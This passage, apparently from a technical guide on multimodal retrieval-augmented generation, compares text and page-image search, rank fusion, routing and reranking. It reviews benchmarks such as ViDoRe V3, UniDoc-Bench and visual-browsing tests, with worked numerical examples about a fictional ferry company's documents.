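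A passage stored as a picture might rank badly just because the model can't read it. To check, the team can repeat the search with every document in the index stored as a picture, which keeps the number of documents the same. Suppose that in the mixed index, the correct passage is in the first five results for 84 questions when stored as text and 47 when stored as a picture. If it is in the first five for 80 questions in the all-picture index, the model reads pictures well enough, and the problem is that text and picture scores aren't comparable. If it is there for only 50, the team should first try sharper images or a different model.

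The mixed test index should have roughly the same proportions of text and images as the real one, since a few dozen texts were enough to ruin CLIP's results. If people will also search with photographs, the test queries should include some. Counting the images in the first ten results is easier but can mislead, because most of a collection's answers may be in its text.

Subtracting the averages is the easiest fix to try, because it changes stored embeddings without retraining anything. The team should then repeat the swap test and also rerun its ordinary searches, in case the correction has made their results worse. The team can also store each picture with a short text about it, which reduced the drop in Sun and colleagues' experiments. If neither fix works, the team can keep text and images in separate indexes, as described in "Combining separate text and image searches".

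## Combining separate text and image searches

Separate indexes avoid comparing text scores directly with image scores, but the system still has to select which results to give the language model. It can run both searches and merge their results (fusion), choose one index for each question (routing), or pool the results of both searches and order them with a reranker.

### Merging two ranked lists

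The most widely recommended merging method, reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), ignores the scores and uses only the ranks:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(p)=\sum_i\frac{1}{k+r_i(p)}$$

Here $r_i(p)$ is the rank of page $p$ in search $i$, and $k$ is a constant, usually 60. *LITTA* (2026), for example, sets $k = 60$ when merging results from page-image searches for several rewordings of the same question.

Suppose someone asks about Calder's northern routes. Page 23, which has the passenger chart, comes first in the image search but 20th in the text search, so its RRF score is 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289. A page of general remarks about passenger numbers comes fifth in both searches and scores 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308, so it ranks above the chart.

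The chart loses because a constant of 60 makes first place worth only 7% more than fifth. With a constant of 5, the chart would win. A page that only one search returns is at an even greater disadvantage. Even in first place, it scores 0.0164, slightly less than a page ranked 61st by both searches. RRF therefore favors pages that both searches return, which makes it poorly suited to evidence that exists only as a chart.

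Another method, described in *IRPAPERS* (2026), rescales each search's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with chosen weights. Rescaling is necessary because a late-interaction score grows with the length of the question, while a cosine similarity never exceeds 1.

Suppose the image scores run from 10 to 14, with the chart page at 14 and the general page at 11. After rescaling, the two pages' scores become 1 and 0.25. If the text scores run from 0.30 to 0.70, with the chart page at 0.40 and the general page at 0.55, the pages' scores become 0.25 and 0.625. With equal weights, the chart page gets 0.625 and the general page 0.44, so the chart page's big lead in the image search now affects the combined score. But one unusually high or low score changes the scale for the whole list.

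The system can also skip the merged ranking and take the union of the two sets of results, as Gao and colleagues describe. If it takes the top five from each search, Calder's chart is certain to be included. But half of the places then go to the weaker search, however poor its results are.

Merging can improve average results while making results worse for some questions. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, measured this for keyword search combined with embedding search on seven text collections. With their main embedding model, a weighted sum of scores beat embedding search alone on average in every collection, but ranked the relevant documents lower on 8% to 21% of questions. RRF lowered their ranking more often than the weighted sum did wherever embedding search was clearly the stronger method, and it improved the average only where the two methods were about equally good.

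Their test had no images, but the results in *VL-DocIR* (2026) fit the same pattern. Keyword search over OCR text had a recall of 61.7 in the first ten results, while a page-image search that also used document context had 78.2. Merging them with RRF raised recall to only 78.7, although the gain was 2.0 points when averaged another way. When the page-image results had already been reranked, adding the keyword results lowered nDCG@10. Merging first and reranking afterwards makes more sense.

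A team can reuse its audit questions to compare how much of the evidence its text and image searches each find. If one finds far more, RRF is a bad choice, even though several popular search products recommend it or offer no other method. The team should instead give the stronger search most of the weight, or use it alone.

### Sending each question to one index

A router is a model that reads the question and decides where to search. Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UniversalRAG*, gave theirs seven options: paragraphs, whole documents, tables, images, video clips, full videos, or no search at all. The router can choose several at once. These are the shares of questions on which it chose wrongly:

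| Router | Datasets like its training data | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained to route | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| InternVL3.5-1B, trained to route | 6.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5, given instructions and examples | 27.7% | 22.6% |
| Trained router, with a fallback when it is unsure | 4.0% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote of three routers | 1.7% | 21.4% |

The column for new datasets is the better guide, because a trained router could do well on the training datasets just by recognising their style. Yeo and colleagues labelled the training questions by dataset, so every question from a table dataset, for instance, had the same correct route. On unfamiliar questions, even the best router was wrong about one time in five. A model newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, might do better, but it's impossible to tell from some questions, like the one about Calder's northern routes, where the answer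 is.

Whether a router with an error rate of 20% is acceptable depends on the collection. In the audit example, text search had a recall of 0.9 on text questions and 0.2 on figure questions. Suppose image search has a recall of 0.7 on text questions and 0.6 on figure questions. Compared with text search alone, a router that is right 80% of the time lowers recall on text questions to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 and raises recall on figure questions to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. If 60% of questions depend on text and 15% on figures, overall recall rises by 0.024, leaving tables aside. In the archive of contracts, where the shares were 95% and 2%, it falls by 0.032. A router for that archive should choose image search only when it is very confident.

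Searching everything can also make answers worse. Yeo and colleagues tested a baseline that searched every collection and gave all the results to Qwen3-VL-8B. It averaged 34.1, below the 35.6 that the same model scored with no search, while the best trained router reached 42.4. Most of the baseline's results were irrelevant, since they included video for questions about text. A text search and an image search over the same annual report should return much less irrelevant material.

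A router can use scores from a preliminary search as well as the question itself. Li, Zhang and Ming (2026), in *Beyond the Query*, compared routers with and without these scores. The scores helped during development, but on 720 new questions about documents, audio and video, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

The same group tested running a page-image search after every text search. Across 200 document questions, the extra search improved 19 answers, worsened 2 and left the rest unchanged. It added about 22 milliseconds to a text search that took 89, so there is little reason to skip it.

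The larger saving comes from what the language model has to read. Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, tested this without any search, giving models from OpenAI and Google whole documents as either OCR text or page images. Exactly one of the two formats led to a correct answer on 19% to 25% of questions. They then trained a simple router on the words of the question to choose the format:

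| Format | Correct answers | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Always text | 63.6% | 2.5 s |
| Chosen by the router | 66.2% | 3.1 s |
| Always images | 67.7% | 4.4 s |

The router was faster than always using images but less accurate. Images succeeded where text failed on 13.2% of the training examples, so a perfect router might have gained about 13 points over text, but this one gained 2.6.

### Reranking the results

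A reranker removes the need to merge results by formula or predict which search will suit the question. The system could take 50 pages from each search, remove duplicates, and have one model score every remaining page against the question. That model could still favour one modality, and it needs every candidate in a form it can process. A text reranker can judge the text version of a page that the image search found, but not the bars in Calder's chart.

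The best evidence on reranking comes from *ViDoRe V3*, the successor to the page-retrieval benchmarks in "Searching images of pages". Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) collected 26,000 pages in English and French, including bank reports, aircraft maintenance manuals and physics lectures. They wrote or generated 3,099 questions, had people verify them all, and translated each one into five other languages. Many of the question writers saw only a summary, which kept them from copying the page's wording. A VLM discarded pages that looked irrelevant to a question, and people judged the rest. Two of the ten collections are private, so developers can't tune their models to them.

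Loison and colleagues used one embedding model, Jina-v4, to search both the extracted text and the page images, then added a different reranker to each search. The scores are nDCG@10:

| Jina-v4 searching | Alone | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| Page images | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Image search scored higher than text search before reranking but much lower after it. The text reranker, zerank-2, added 13.2 points, while the visual reranker, jina-reranker-m0, added 0.2 and made results worse on four of the ten collections.

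This comparison covers only two products, so it doesn't show that visual reranking fails in general. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-VL reranker, which also accepts images, later raised another model's score on the same benchmark by nearly 14 points. A team should test the reranker it plans to use, in the languages its staff use.

Keyword search also works much better when questions and documents are in the same language. BM25 averaged 20.3 on ViDoRe V3, but most of the questions were in a different language from the documents, so few words could match. On English questions about English documents, it scored 53.0, ahead of the embedding model BGE-M3 at 47.9. The low average is therefore not a good reason for a company that works in one language to drop keyword search.

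Loison and colleagues merged Jina-v4's top five text results with its top five image results, without reranking the combined set. Removing duplicates left 7.35 pages on average, so the two top fives shared about half their pages. The merged set scored 30.2 on F1, against 27.8 for images alone and 25.0 for text alone. Part of that gain may come from the shorter list, because F1 penalises irrelevant pages.

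A good reranker makes the choice of merging method less important. In Chauhan and Agarwal's text experiments, merged candidates and those from embedding search alone differed by at most 0.011 nDCG@10 after reranking, except where keyword and embedding search were about equally strong.

### Whether the answers improve

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *UniDoc-Bench*, compared whole systems on 1,600 questions about 70,000 PDF pages. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and another language model measured completeness, the share of the facts in the reference answer that appeared in the response. The paper's introduction and its main results table give different figures:

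| What the system searched | Introduction | Results table |
|---|---|---|
| Text and page images separately, five results from each | 68.4% | 65.4% |
| Text | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| Text and page images in one joint index | 64.1% | 63.7–63.9% |
| Page images | 54.5% | 52.7% |

Fusion ranks first and images alone rank last in both versions, but text and the joint index swap places. The size of fusion's lead is also uncertain, because the scores by question type in the same results table average 63.7% for text, which would make the lead less than two points. Changing the language model made a much bigger difference. With fusion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.0%, 11.6 points above GPT-4.1.

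The breakdown by question type is more useful than the average for choosing between fusion and a joint index. Fusion scored 61.9% on questions that needed only an image, compared with about 46% for the joint indexes. On questions that needed only text, the joint indexes scored about 77% and fusion scored 69.5%. A tendency in the joint indexes to rank text above images, as described in "Ranking text and images in a single list", would produce this pattern.

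Loison and colleagues also tested answers, using the eight public collections. Some of their questions concern general knowledge, which a model can answer without finding anything. To separate these, they asked six language models every question without giving them any documents. A question counted as easy if any model answered it correctly, and hard if none did. Overall, 48.6% were easy, including over 86% of the computer science and physics questions but only 30% of those about French companies. "Hard" means that the answer wasn't in the models' stored knowledge, though the reasoning may be simple. The hard questions are the better guide for a company whose documents are private.

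These are the percentages of correct answers from Gemini 3 Pro:

| Evidence supplied | Hard | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, from the reranked text search | 52.1 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| Page images, from the best image search | 54.5 | 74.1 | 64.5 |
| Both sets of results | 54.7 | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| The correct pages, as images | 64.7 | 79.7 | 72.6 |

Loison and colleagues conclude that using both text and images works best on hard questions, but its lead of 0.2 points over images alone is too small to separate the two. When they repeated the whole process five times on two of the collections, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The lead of images over text is more believable because it reappears when the model receives the same retrieved pages in either form, with 51.7% correct from text and 54.5% from images.

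The gap of about ten points to the correct pages is much larger than any difference between formats, so finding the right pages is the more valuable improvement. Even with those pages, the model got more than a third of the hard questions wrong. (ViDoRe V3 also tests whether models can point to their evidence, which "Checking that an answer rests on its evidence" covers.)

### Why the benchmarks disagree about images

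On UniDoc-Bench, images alone finished about ten points behind text. On ViDoRe V3 they roughly tied with text overall and led on hard questions.

The main reason is probably that Peng and colleagues' text system searched only text but gave GPT-4.1 the figures and tables linked to each passage as images. It scored 61.6% on questions that needed only an image, which would be hard to explain if the model had received only text. By contrast, the text system in ViDoRe V3 supplied only extracted text.

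Poor search doesn't explain the weak result for images. On those questions, UniDoc-Bench's page-image search found 87.8% of the evidence, compared with 72.4% for its text search, yet the answers from page images were only 48.6% complete. GPT-4.1 evidently did better with a cropped figure and its surrounding text than with ten whole pages.

The language models also differ. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, and newer models seem to read pages better. Pottanigari and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only the correct pages. All four answered more questions correctly from images than from OCR text, though part of the difference may have come from content the OCR missed.

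UniDoc-Bench is therefore weak evidence against using page images. It is better evidence for searching the text and then showing the model the figure, a cheap design that the audit in "Why most systems search only text, and when that is enough" also suggested.

Newer scores update only the retrieval results. When ILLUIN Technology's *ViDoRe V3* (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best average across all languages was 57.6. The best search model in the later paper scored 59.8, and Alibaba's reranker reached 66.7, possibly under different settings, so some of the ten-point gap may have closed. The public leaderboard, MTEB's *ViDoRe V3* page, covers only page retrieval, so it doesn't measure how well current models answer questions. The answer results come from late-2025 models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which newer models have replaced.

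### Image embeddings or image descriptions

A team could search for both kinds of evidence without an image index by describing every picture in words. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) compares this with embedding the pictures directly. Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues wrote 40 questions about one large company's earnings calls, each requiring both a transcript passage and a slide. One system used GPT-5 to describe the slides and an OpenAI text model to embed the descriptions, while the other used Jina-v4 to embed the slides directly.

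Direct embedding ranked the evidence higher. Its nDCG@5 was 0.654 against 0.545, and its mean average precision, which also increases when relevant items are nearer the top, was 0.523 against 0.396. But recall, the share of the relevant items that appeared in the first five results, was nearly the same, at 0.553 against 0.536. A language model that reads all five results would have received about the same amount of the evidence either way.

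Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in the descriptions. The experiment can't establish that, because the two systems also used different embedding models. One embedded the descriptions with text-embedding-ada-002, from 2022, and the other used Jina-v4, from 2025. Embedding the descriptions with Jina-v4 as well would have separated the two effects.

GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the image system's answers 61% of the time. That result reflects reading as well as search, because the image system's language model received the slides while the other system's received only descriptions. A team can search descriptions and still pass the original slide to the model, but Lumer and colleagues didn't test that combination. The study used 40 questions about a single company, which is enough reason to test both systems on one's own slides but not to rebuild an index.

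### Choosing a set-up

Published costs are hard to compare because they depend on how much material each system sends to the model. In Peng and colleagues' test, text was the most expensive option at 3.6 cents per question, because the passages and linked figures used many tokens. In Pottanigari and colleagues' test, the text of the correct pages cost 0.6 cents and their images cost 0.9 cents. Fusion was the slowest option in Peng and colleagues' test, partly because their system searched the text before the images. Running the two searches at the same time would reduce the delay.

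The table gives a starting point for each kind of collection. The costs and times are Peng and colleagues' averages per question with GPT-4.1 and no reranker, unless the table cites another source.

| Collection and questions | Budget | First choice | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and policies; questions about wording | Low | Text search with a text reranker | 0.6 cents and 3.3 s to answer from the correct pages (Pottanigari and colleagues) |
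| Reports with well-captioned charts; some questions about figures | Low for indexing, higher per question | Text search that passes linked figures to the model | 3.6 cents, 7.3 s |
| Slides and brochures; questions mostly about charts or layout | Low per question, but needs an image index | Page-image search and a recent VLM | 1.2 cents, 5.6 s |
| Mixed reports; unpredictable questions and costly mistakes | High | Both searches, merged and then reranked | 2.9 cents, 9.4 s |
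| Separate stores of manuals, photographs and video; questions that usually name what they want | Medium | A router that searches several stores when unsure | Not measured in cents; routing between text and image input took 3.1 s, against 4.4 s for always using images (Pottanigari and colleagues) |
| An existing joint index; mostly text questions | Medium | Keep it if it passes the screenshot test | 2.2 cents, 7.9 s |

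## Questions that need text and images together

Merging two searches, or choosing between them, is enough when a single page answers the question. For some questions the system needs both text and images, and has to use what it finds in one to search the other. There are three main kinds:

- A photograph whose subject the system must identify before it can search any text. Someone photographs a ferry and asks when it was built.
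- A chain through text, a table and an image. Someone asks, "In the quarter when Calder gave up Port Ellery, were the northern routes busier than the southern ones, and what did the company spend on fuel that year?" Page 14 dates the closure to March 2025, which determines the bars to compare on page 23 and the column to read on page 62. Neither the chart nor the table mentions Port Ellery.
- A document that shares a principle with the question but not its words or appearance. An engineer photographs a snapped propeller shaft and asks why it broke. The curved ridges on the broken surface are a sign of metal fatigue, and the best explanation in the archive is a page about a bicycle crank.

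### From a photograph to an answer

To answer the ferry question, a system has to identify the ship, find the passage about its construction and read the date correctly. Suppose it succeeds at these steps 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$0.7\times0.8\times0.9=0.504$$

About half the answers are wrong, although no single step fails more than 30% of the time. Improving the weakest step helps most. Raising identification to 0.8 increases overall accuracy to 0.576, while even perfect reading would increase it only to 0.56.

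The three steps are only roughly independent. Suppose a team measured the search by giving it every ship's correct name, and the reading by supplying every correct passage. Famous ships are easier at all three steps because they have more photographs and longer articles. If half the photographs show famous ships, with success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, and half show obscure ones, with rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85, the averages are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying those averages gives 50%, but the full chain succeeds 53% of the time. Measuring each step only on the questions that passed the previous ones avoids this error, because the product of those rates is exactly the chain's success rate.

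A larger departure occurs when the model answers without completing the chain. *UniHEAR* (2026) instructs its model to use its own knowledge if the retrieved text lacks the answer. If this gives the correct answer for 30% of the broken chains, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Systems that search repeatedly can also recover from a wrong identification, for example by noticing that the article describes a ship with a different funnel.

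### Visual questions over an encyclopedia

InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA) are the usual tests for questions about photographs whose subject must be identified. According to *Learning to Search* (2026), InfoSeek has about 1.3 million combinations of image, question and answer, linked to about 11,000 Wikipedia pages. E-VQA has over 221,000 question-answer pairs about some 16,700 species, landmarks and other entities. Older tests such as OK-VQA ask for more general knowledge, much of which models now learn in training, as *Ground Then Rank* (2026) points out.

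A typical system searches twice. In *WikiSeeker* (2026), one encoder matches the photograph to reference images, and another matches the question to sections of articles. The image encoder is usually related to CLIP, which is good at finding things that look alike, so it can fail when different species look alike or when a building looks different from another side. In one example from *Beyond Visual Similarity* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the encoder EVA-CLIP was given a photograph of a white-necked raven and ranked the right species fifth, behind other birds.

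They trained a retriever, KBMR, to match identity instead. A VLM judged whether pairs of images showed the same entity, and its probability of answering "yes" became a graded target for training, in place of the usual right-or-wrong labels. With the same method of choosing wrong images, graded targets raised recall@1 on E-VQA from 16.4% to 24.7%. Recall here is the share of questions whose correct article is among the first k results:

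| Retriever | E-VQA, recall@1 | E-VQA, recall@20 | InfoSeek, recall@1 | InfoSeek, recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GME | 10.7 | 44.6 | 38.7 | 67.8 |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 13.3 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 77.9 |
| KBMR | 24.7 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 84.4 |

GME, one of the general-purpose models from "One embedding model for text, images and documents", did worse than EVA-CLIP, so a model can evidently be good at many kinds of search without being good at telling similar birds apart.

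Xu and colleagues then replaced only the retriever in five existing set-ups. Answer scores rose by 4.5 to 9.2 points on E-VQA and by 7.3 to 9.3 on InfoSeek, and the best set-up reached 54.7 on E-VQA and 50.8 on InfoSeek. Adding a reranker to a system called EchoSight raised its E-VQA score from 19.4 to 41.8, while the new retriever alone raised it to 27.6. On InfoSeek the retriever helped more, adding 8.3 points compared with 3.6 from the reranker. The reranker probably helped more on E-VQA because EVA-CLIP often had the right article in its first 20 results but seldom in first place, so the reranker could often move it up.

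*MG²-RAG* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest E-VQA score in these papers, 60.3, using GPT-5.2 to write the answers. That score isn't comparable with Xu and colleagues' 54.7. EVA-CLIP's recall@1 for matching photographs to reference images was 30.0% in one paper and 13.3% in the other, so the test conditions must have differed. Without searching the encyclopedia, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 40.3 on E-VQA, two thirds of its score with search, and 29.3 on InfoSeek. Search added 20 points on E-VQA and 10 on InfoSeek.

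Sometimes another picture is more useful than an article. If a photograph shows a car from an odd angle, or a plant before it flowers, pictures of the same thing from other angles or at other stages may settle what it is. *MRAG-Bench* (2024) collects 1,353 multiple-choice questions of this sort in nine scenarios. All 14 models that its creators tested gained more from retrieved images than from retrieved text. Even so, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, improved by only 5.82 points when given the correct images, while people improved by 33.16. (Failures to use good evidence are the subject of "Why models misread evidence they have been given".)

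### Documents that share only a principle

An embedding search for the broken shaft would probably return other shafts. To find the page about the bicycle crank, the system has to infer that the ridges indicate fatigue. It can do this before searching by having a VLM interpret the photograph and write a query such as "fatigue failure under repeated load". This turns a hard image search into an easy text search, but if the VLM mistakes fatigue for corrosion, the search will return the wrong explanation.

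Two benchmarks test retrieval of this kind. *MRMR* (2025) has 1,502 questions from 23 fields, including some that require interpreting microscope slides. A text-embedding model that searched descriptions of the images scored highest, ahead of the models that embedded the images themselves. *MM-BRIGHT* (2026) has 2,803 real questions from 29 technical fields, many with diagrams or screenshots. The best multimodal retriever scored 27.6 nDCG@10 when given both the text and the image of each question, while the best text retriever scored 32.2 from the text alone.

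The strongest text retrievers were trained in reasoning and most of the multimodal ones were not, so a multimodal model with similar training might do better. The results therefore don't show that the images are useless. For a team choosing a system now, they favour interpreting the image in words first. Retrieval still needs to improve a great deal, since a score of 32 means that relevant documents are often missing from the first ten results.

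### Linking image regions to text

When a question requires a chain of documents, the next document in the chain may not resemble the question at all. A graph can record the connections in advance. Its nodes are items such as passages, images and named entities, and its edges link related items.

The simplest links come from the layout of the document. In *Multimodal RAG for Unstructured Data*, R and Upadhya (2025) built a graph connecting each passage to the tables, images and formulas next to it. In their test, embedding search had the correct piece in its first three results for 70% of questions, compared with 68% for following the graph and 79% for combining the two.

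MG²-RAG makes finer links, connecting names in the text to the image regions that show them. It first extracts the names in each passage and the grammatical relations between those names. A segmentation model then searches the accompanying images for each named thing and cuts out the regions that show it. The name and its regions become one node, linked to the passage and to the full image. Earlier graph methods usually had a VLM describe the images in words and built the graph from the descriptions. Skipping that step made the graph 43 times faster to build on average, though 100,000 documents still took 63 hours on one GPU.

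To search, the system scores everything against the question by cosine similarity, and then spreads the scores along the links:

$$r_{\ell+1}=\alpha W r_\ell+(1-\alpha)\,r_0$$

- $r_0$ is the list of starting scores, and $r_\ell$ the list after $\ell$ rounds.
- $W$ divides each node's score among its neighbours.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score that comes through the links.

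Suppose a user's photograph of a ferry matches a reference photograph of the same ship. The reference photograph links to the ship's name, which links to a passage about the shipyard. The reference photograph starts with a score of 1, and the name and passage start at 0. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and each score split equally among neighbours, the scores settle at 0.58 for the reference photograph, 0.33 for the name and 0.08 for the passage. The passage resembles nothing in the question, but it ranks above every passage that has no connection to the ship.

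The measured gain over plain similarity search is small. Recall@1 rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on E-VQA and from 56.5% to 59.6% on InfoSeek, and recall within the first 50 results differed by less than a percentage point. Dai and colleagues also report that removing the spreading step cut recall@1 from 57.8% to 25.5% on a smaller collection. This drop is a poor estimate of what a graph adds, because the system without that step may have been worse than an ordinary embedding search.

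With the same language model, MG²-RAG beat EchoSight by 2.6 points on E-VQA's single-step questions but by only 0.5 on all questions together, so its advantage on multi-step questions must have been smaller than 0.5, or negative. These results therefore don't show the larger benefit that a graph should bring to multi-step questions. A team with a working embedding search has little reason to build a graph like this for photograph questions. Linking each chart to its neighbouring text, as Microsoft's sample application does, is much less work and seems worth trying first.

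Another way to handle chains is to split the question. *AutothinkRAG* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model judges how complex a question is and splits it if necessary. It would split the Calder question into questions about the date of the closure, the chart and the table. A small VLM describes the relevant images, and a language model reasons over the descriptions and the retrieved text. On MMLongBench, a test of questions about long documents, the system answered 51.3% correctly, compared with 44.4% for RAG-Anything, an earlier graph system. Without the splitting step, it scored 47.2%.

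On a second test, DocBench, it scored 82.1% against 75.5%, mostly because it was better at declining questions that couldn't be answered from the document (81.3% against 52.8%). On questions that needed images or tables, it led by only a point.

### Searching in several steps

An agent doesn't need the connections in advance, because it can search, read the results and decide what to search for next. The agents in *VisSearch-Bench*, a test by Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), have five tools: web search, a page reader, image search by text, reverse image search (which finds pages containing similar pictures) and a tool for cropping and enlarging images.

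For the ferry, an agent might first crop the emblem on the funnel and run a reverse image search on it, which gives the company's name. A text search then finds the company's fleet list, which includes two nearly identical sister ships. The agent searches for photographs of both and compares their windows with those in the original picture. After identifying the ship, it searches for the ship's history and finds the date. A single search with the whole photograph might have returned pictures of the harbour.

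Early systems of this kind, such as AVIS, had separate modules for planning, searching and looking, according to *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026). Newer ones use a single VLM trained to do all three. In *VGR-Searcher*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's successful searches, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 66.2% after imitation and to 68.9% after reinforcement learning.

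These searches are long. On one hard benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 85.5 tool calls and 120,000 tokens per question. About 54 of the calls were text searches or page reads, and 31 involved images. That much work may be acceptable for an investigation, but hardly for a help desk.

### How well current models browse

MM-BrowseComp (2025) has expert-written questions that require evidence from images as well as text on the web. Several successors followed in 2026. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions with checkable intermediate goals, and *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) uses only evidence that agents can reach through public sources. Guo and colleagues tested models on these and two related benchmarks in November 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with search tools, and in brackets without them:

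| Model | MM-BrowseComp | BrowseComp-V³ | VisBrowse-Bench | MMSearch-Plus | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 71.4 (21.9) | 70.0 (26.3) | 81.1 (39.1) | 72.3 (26.7) | 50.2 (19.2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2 (18.3) | 64.7 (20.7) | 72.2 (41.4) | 66.2 (28.6) | 43.4 (19.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.4 (15.6) | 63.3 (14.0) | 72.8 (28.4) | 69.8 (9.3) | 47.6 (10.4) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.8 (14.3) | 26.3 (14.7) | 34.3 (24.3) | 44.7 (13.2) | 35.2 (11.8) |
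| VGR-Searcher-9B | 48.2 | 52.0 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 45.4 |

Scores have risen quickly since BrowseComp-V³ came out in February, when the best models scored under 40%. Part of the rise may come from better tools, since each research group supplies its own. The tools may also explain Gemini 4 Argon's low scores, because the older Gemini 3.1 Pro got 50.0% on BrowseComp-V³ with the tools in *MMSearch-OPD*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). A team should therefore test a model with the tools it will use in practice.

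On the harder VisSearch-Bench, which has 204 human-written tasks, the best system, Kimi K3 with search tools, solved 26.5%, and no model solved more than 6.4% without tools. (Kimi K3 is older than the K3.1 Pro in the table.) A third of the tasks ask for a complete set, such as every work in a catalogue that meets some visual condition, and the best accuracy on those was 11.8%. One missed item makes the whole answer wrong, so an agent that judges each of ten items correctly 90% of the time gets the full set only 35% of the time. GPT-5.5 found 44% of the intermediate results required for these tasks but completed only 9% of the tasks.

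Wu and colleagues also varied what the agents could see. All versions received the question's original images. One could then search only text, another received written descriptions of the images it found, and the last could look at those images and crop them:

| Model | Text only | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.3% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
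| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.3% | 19.1% | 22.6% |

Finding images clearly helped the two stronger models, but it is less certain that seeing the images helped more than reading descriptions of them. DeepSeek solved 20 tasks only when it saw the images and 13 only when it read the descriptions, a difference that could easily be chance.

*HiEviDR-Bench*, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests written reports instead of short answers. Each of its 2,000 questions, half of them multimodal, has a graph showing which evidence supports each intermediate claim and which claims support the conclusion. A report can earn up to 20 points in each of five categories. In July 2026 the best system overall was Grok-4.5 with several rounds of search. On the Wikipedia questions, it scored 19.0 for the quality of the report, 9.2 for citations, 5.4 for intermediate claims and 2.9 for the answer.

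The last figure looks worse than it is because a report gets no points for its answer unless it supports every required claim, and only 3.8% to 11.5% of reports did so, depending on the model. A correct answer based on different evidence could therefore score zero. The main scores also combine text-only and multimodal questions, so they don't isolate the difficulty of using images. They do show that good writing in a report is weak evidence that its claims are well supported.

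### Shortcuts around the image

A question can include a photograph and still test mostly text search. A common way to write such questions is to replace a name in a text question with a picture. Once the agent recognises the subject, the remaining steps use only text. *VisBrowse-Bench* says that reverse image search can make even the recognition trivial in MMSearch, an early benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered 74.7% of MMSearch questions without tools.

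Benchmark designers have tried several remedies. VDR-Bench makes agents crop the image repeatedly, so that searching with the whole image isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues discarded every training question that a model could answer without tools. In *ModalSearcher*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced names with indirect descriptions and avoided telling the agent to look for an image. They acknowledge that an agent may still be able to answer the reworded questions from text alone. They also built a 300-question test, divided into 100 questions that come with an image and 200 that require the agent to find one.

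Guo and colleagues' method is the strictest of these. Some of their questions combine two visual clues, each of which fits several candidates. In one example, each clue about an artwork leaves three possible museums, and only the Detroit Institute of Arts fits both. They kept such a question only if removing either clue made the answer ambiguous. The method also seems to produce better training material. A model trained on 1,984 searches for answers to their questions scored 50.0% on BrowseComp-V³, while the same model trained on as many searches from public datasets scored at most 41.0%.

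A team can check its test questions by running the system on them three more times, once with no tools, once with the photograph replaced by the name of its subject, and once with image search switched off. Correct answers without tools come from the model's memory or from the photograph itself. If supplying the name raises the score sharply, identifying the subject is the weak step. If switching off image search doesn't change the score, the questions don't test whether the system can find images, even if they contain photographs.

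## Why models misread evidence they have been given

A model can have the right pages and still answer wrongly, as Gemini 3 Pro did on more than a third of ViDoRe V3's hard questions. Asked what Calder spent on fuel in 2024, a model might give the 2025 figure from the next column.

In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence a model leaves unused. They generated 2,346 questions from passages in 1,173 documents. Half of the questions need one passage, and half combine passages from two pages. For each question, ColQwen2 retrieved 16 pages from a document of 16 to 24 pages, an easy search that missed evidence for only two questions. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model then answered each question twice, once from the 16 page images alone and once from the same images plus their OCR text.

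The OCR text consisted of the 16 short passages that best matched the question's words. Adding it raised accuracy from 35.0% to 50.6% on one-passage questions and from 15.3% to 28.7% on two-passage questions, although the images already showed everything in it. Using the exact text stored in the PDFs instead of OCR roughly doubled the gains.

Xia and colleagues then compared several additions to the page images. These are the gains in percentage points:

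| Added to the 16 page images | One-passage questions | Two-passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected OCR passages | +16.5 | +14.1 |
| OCR text of all 16 pages | +22.1 | +17.9 |
| Image crops of the selected passages | +15.2 | +12.3 |
| Red boxes around those passages on the pages | −3.0 | +0.5 |

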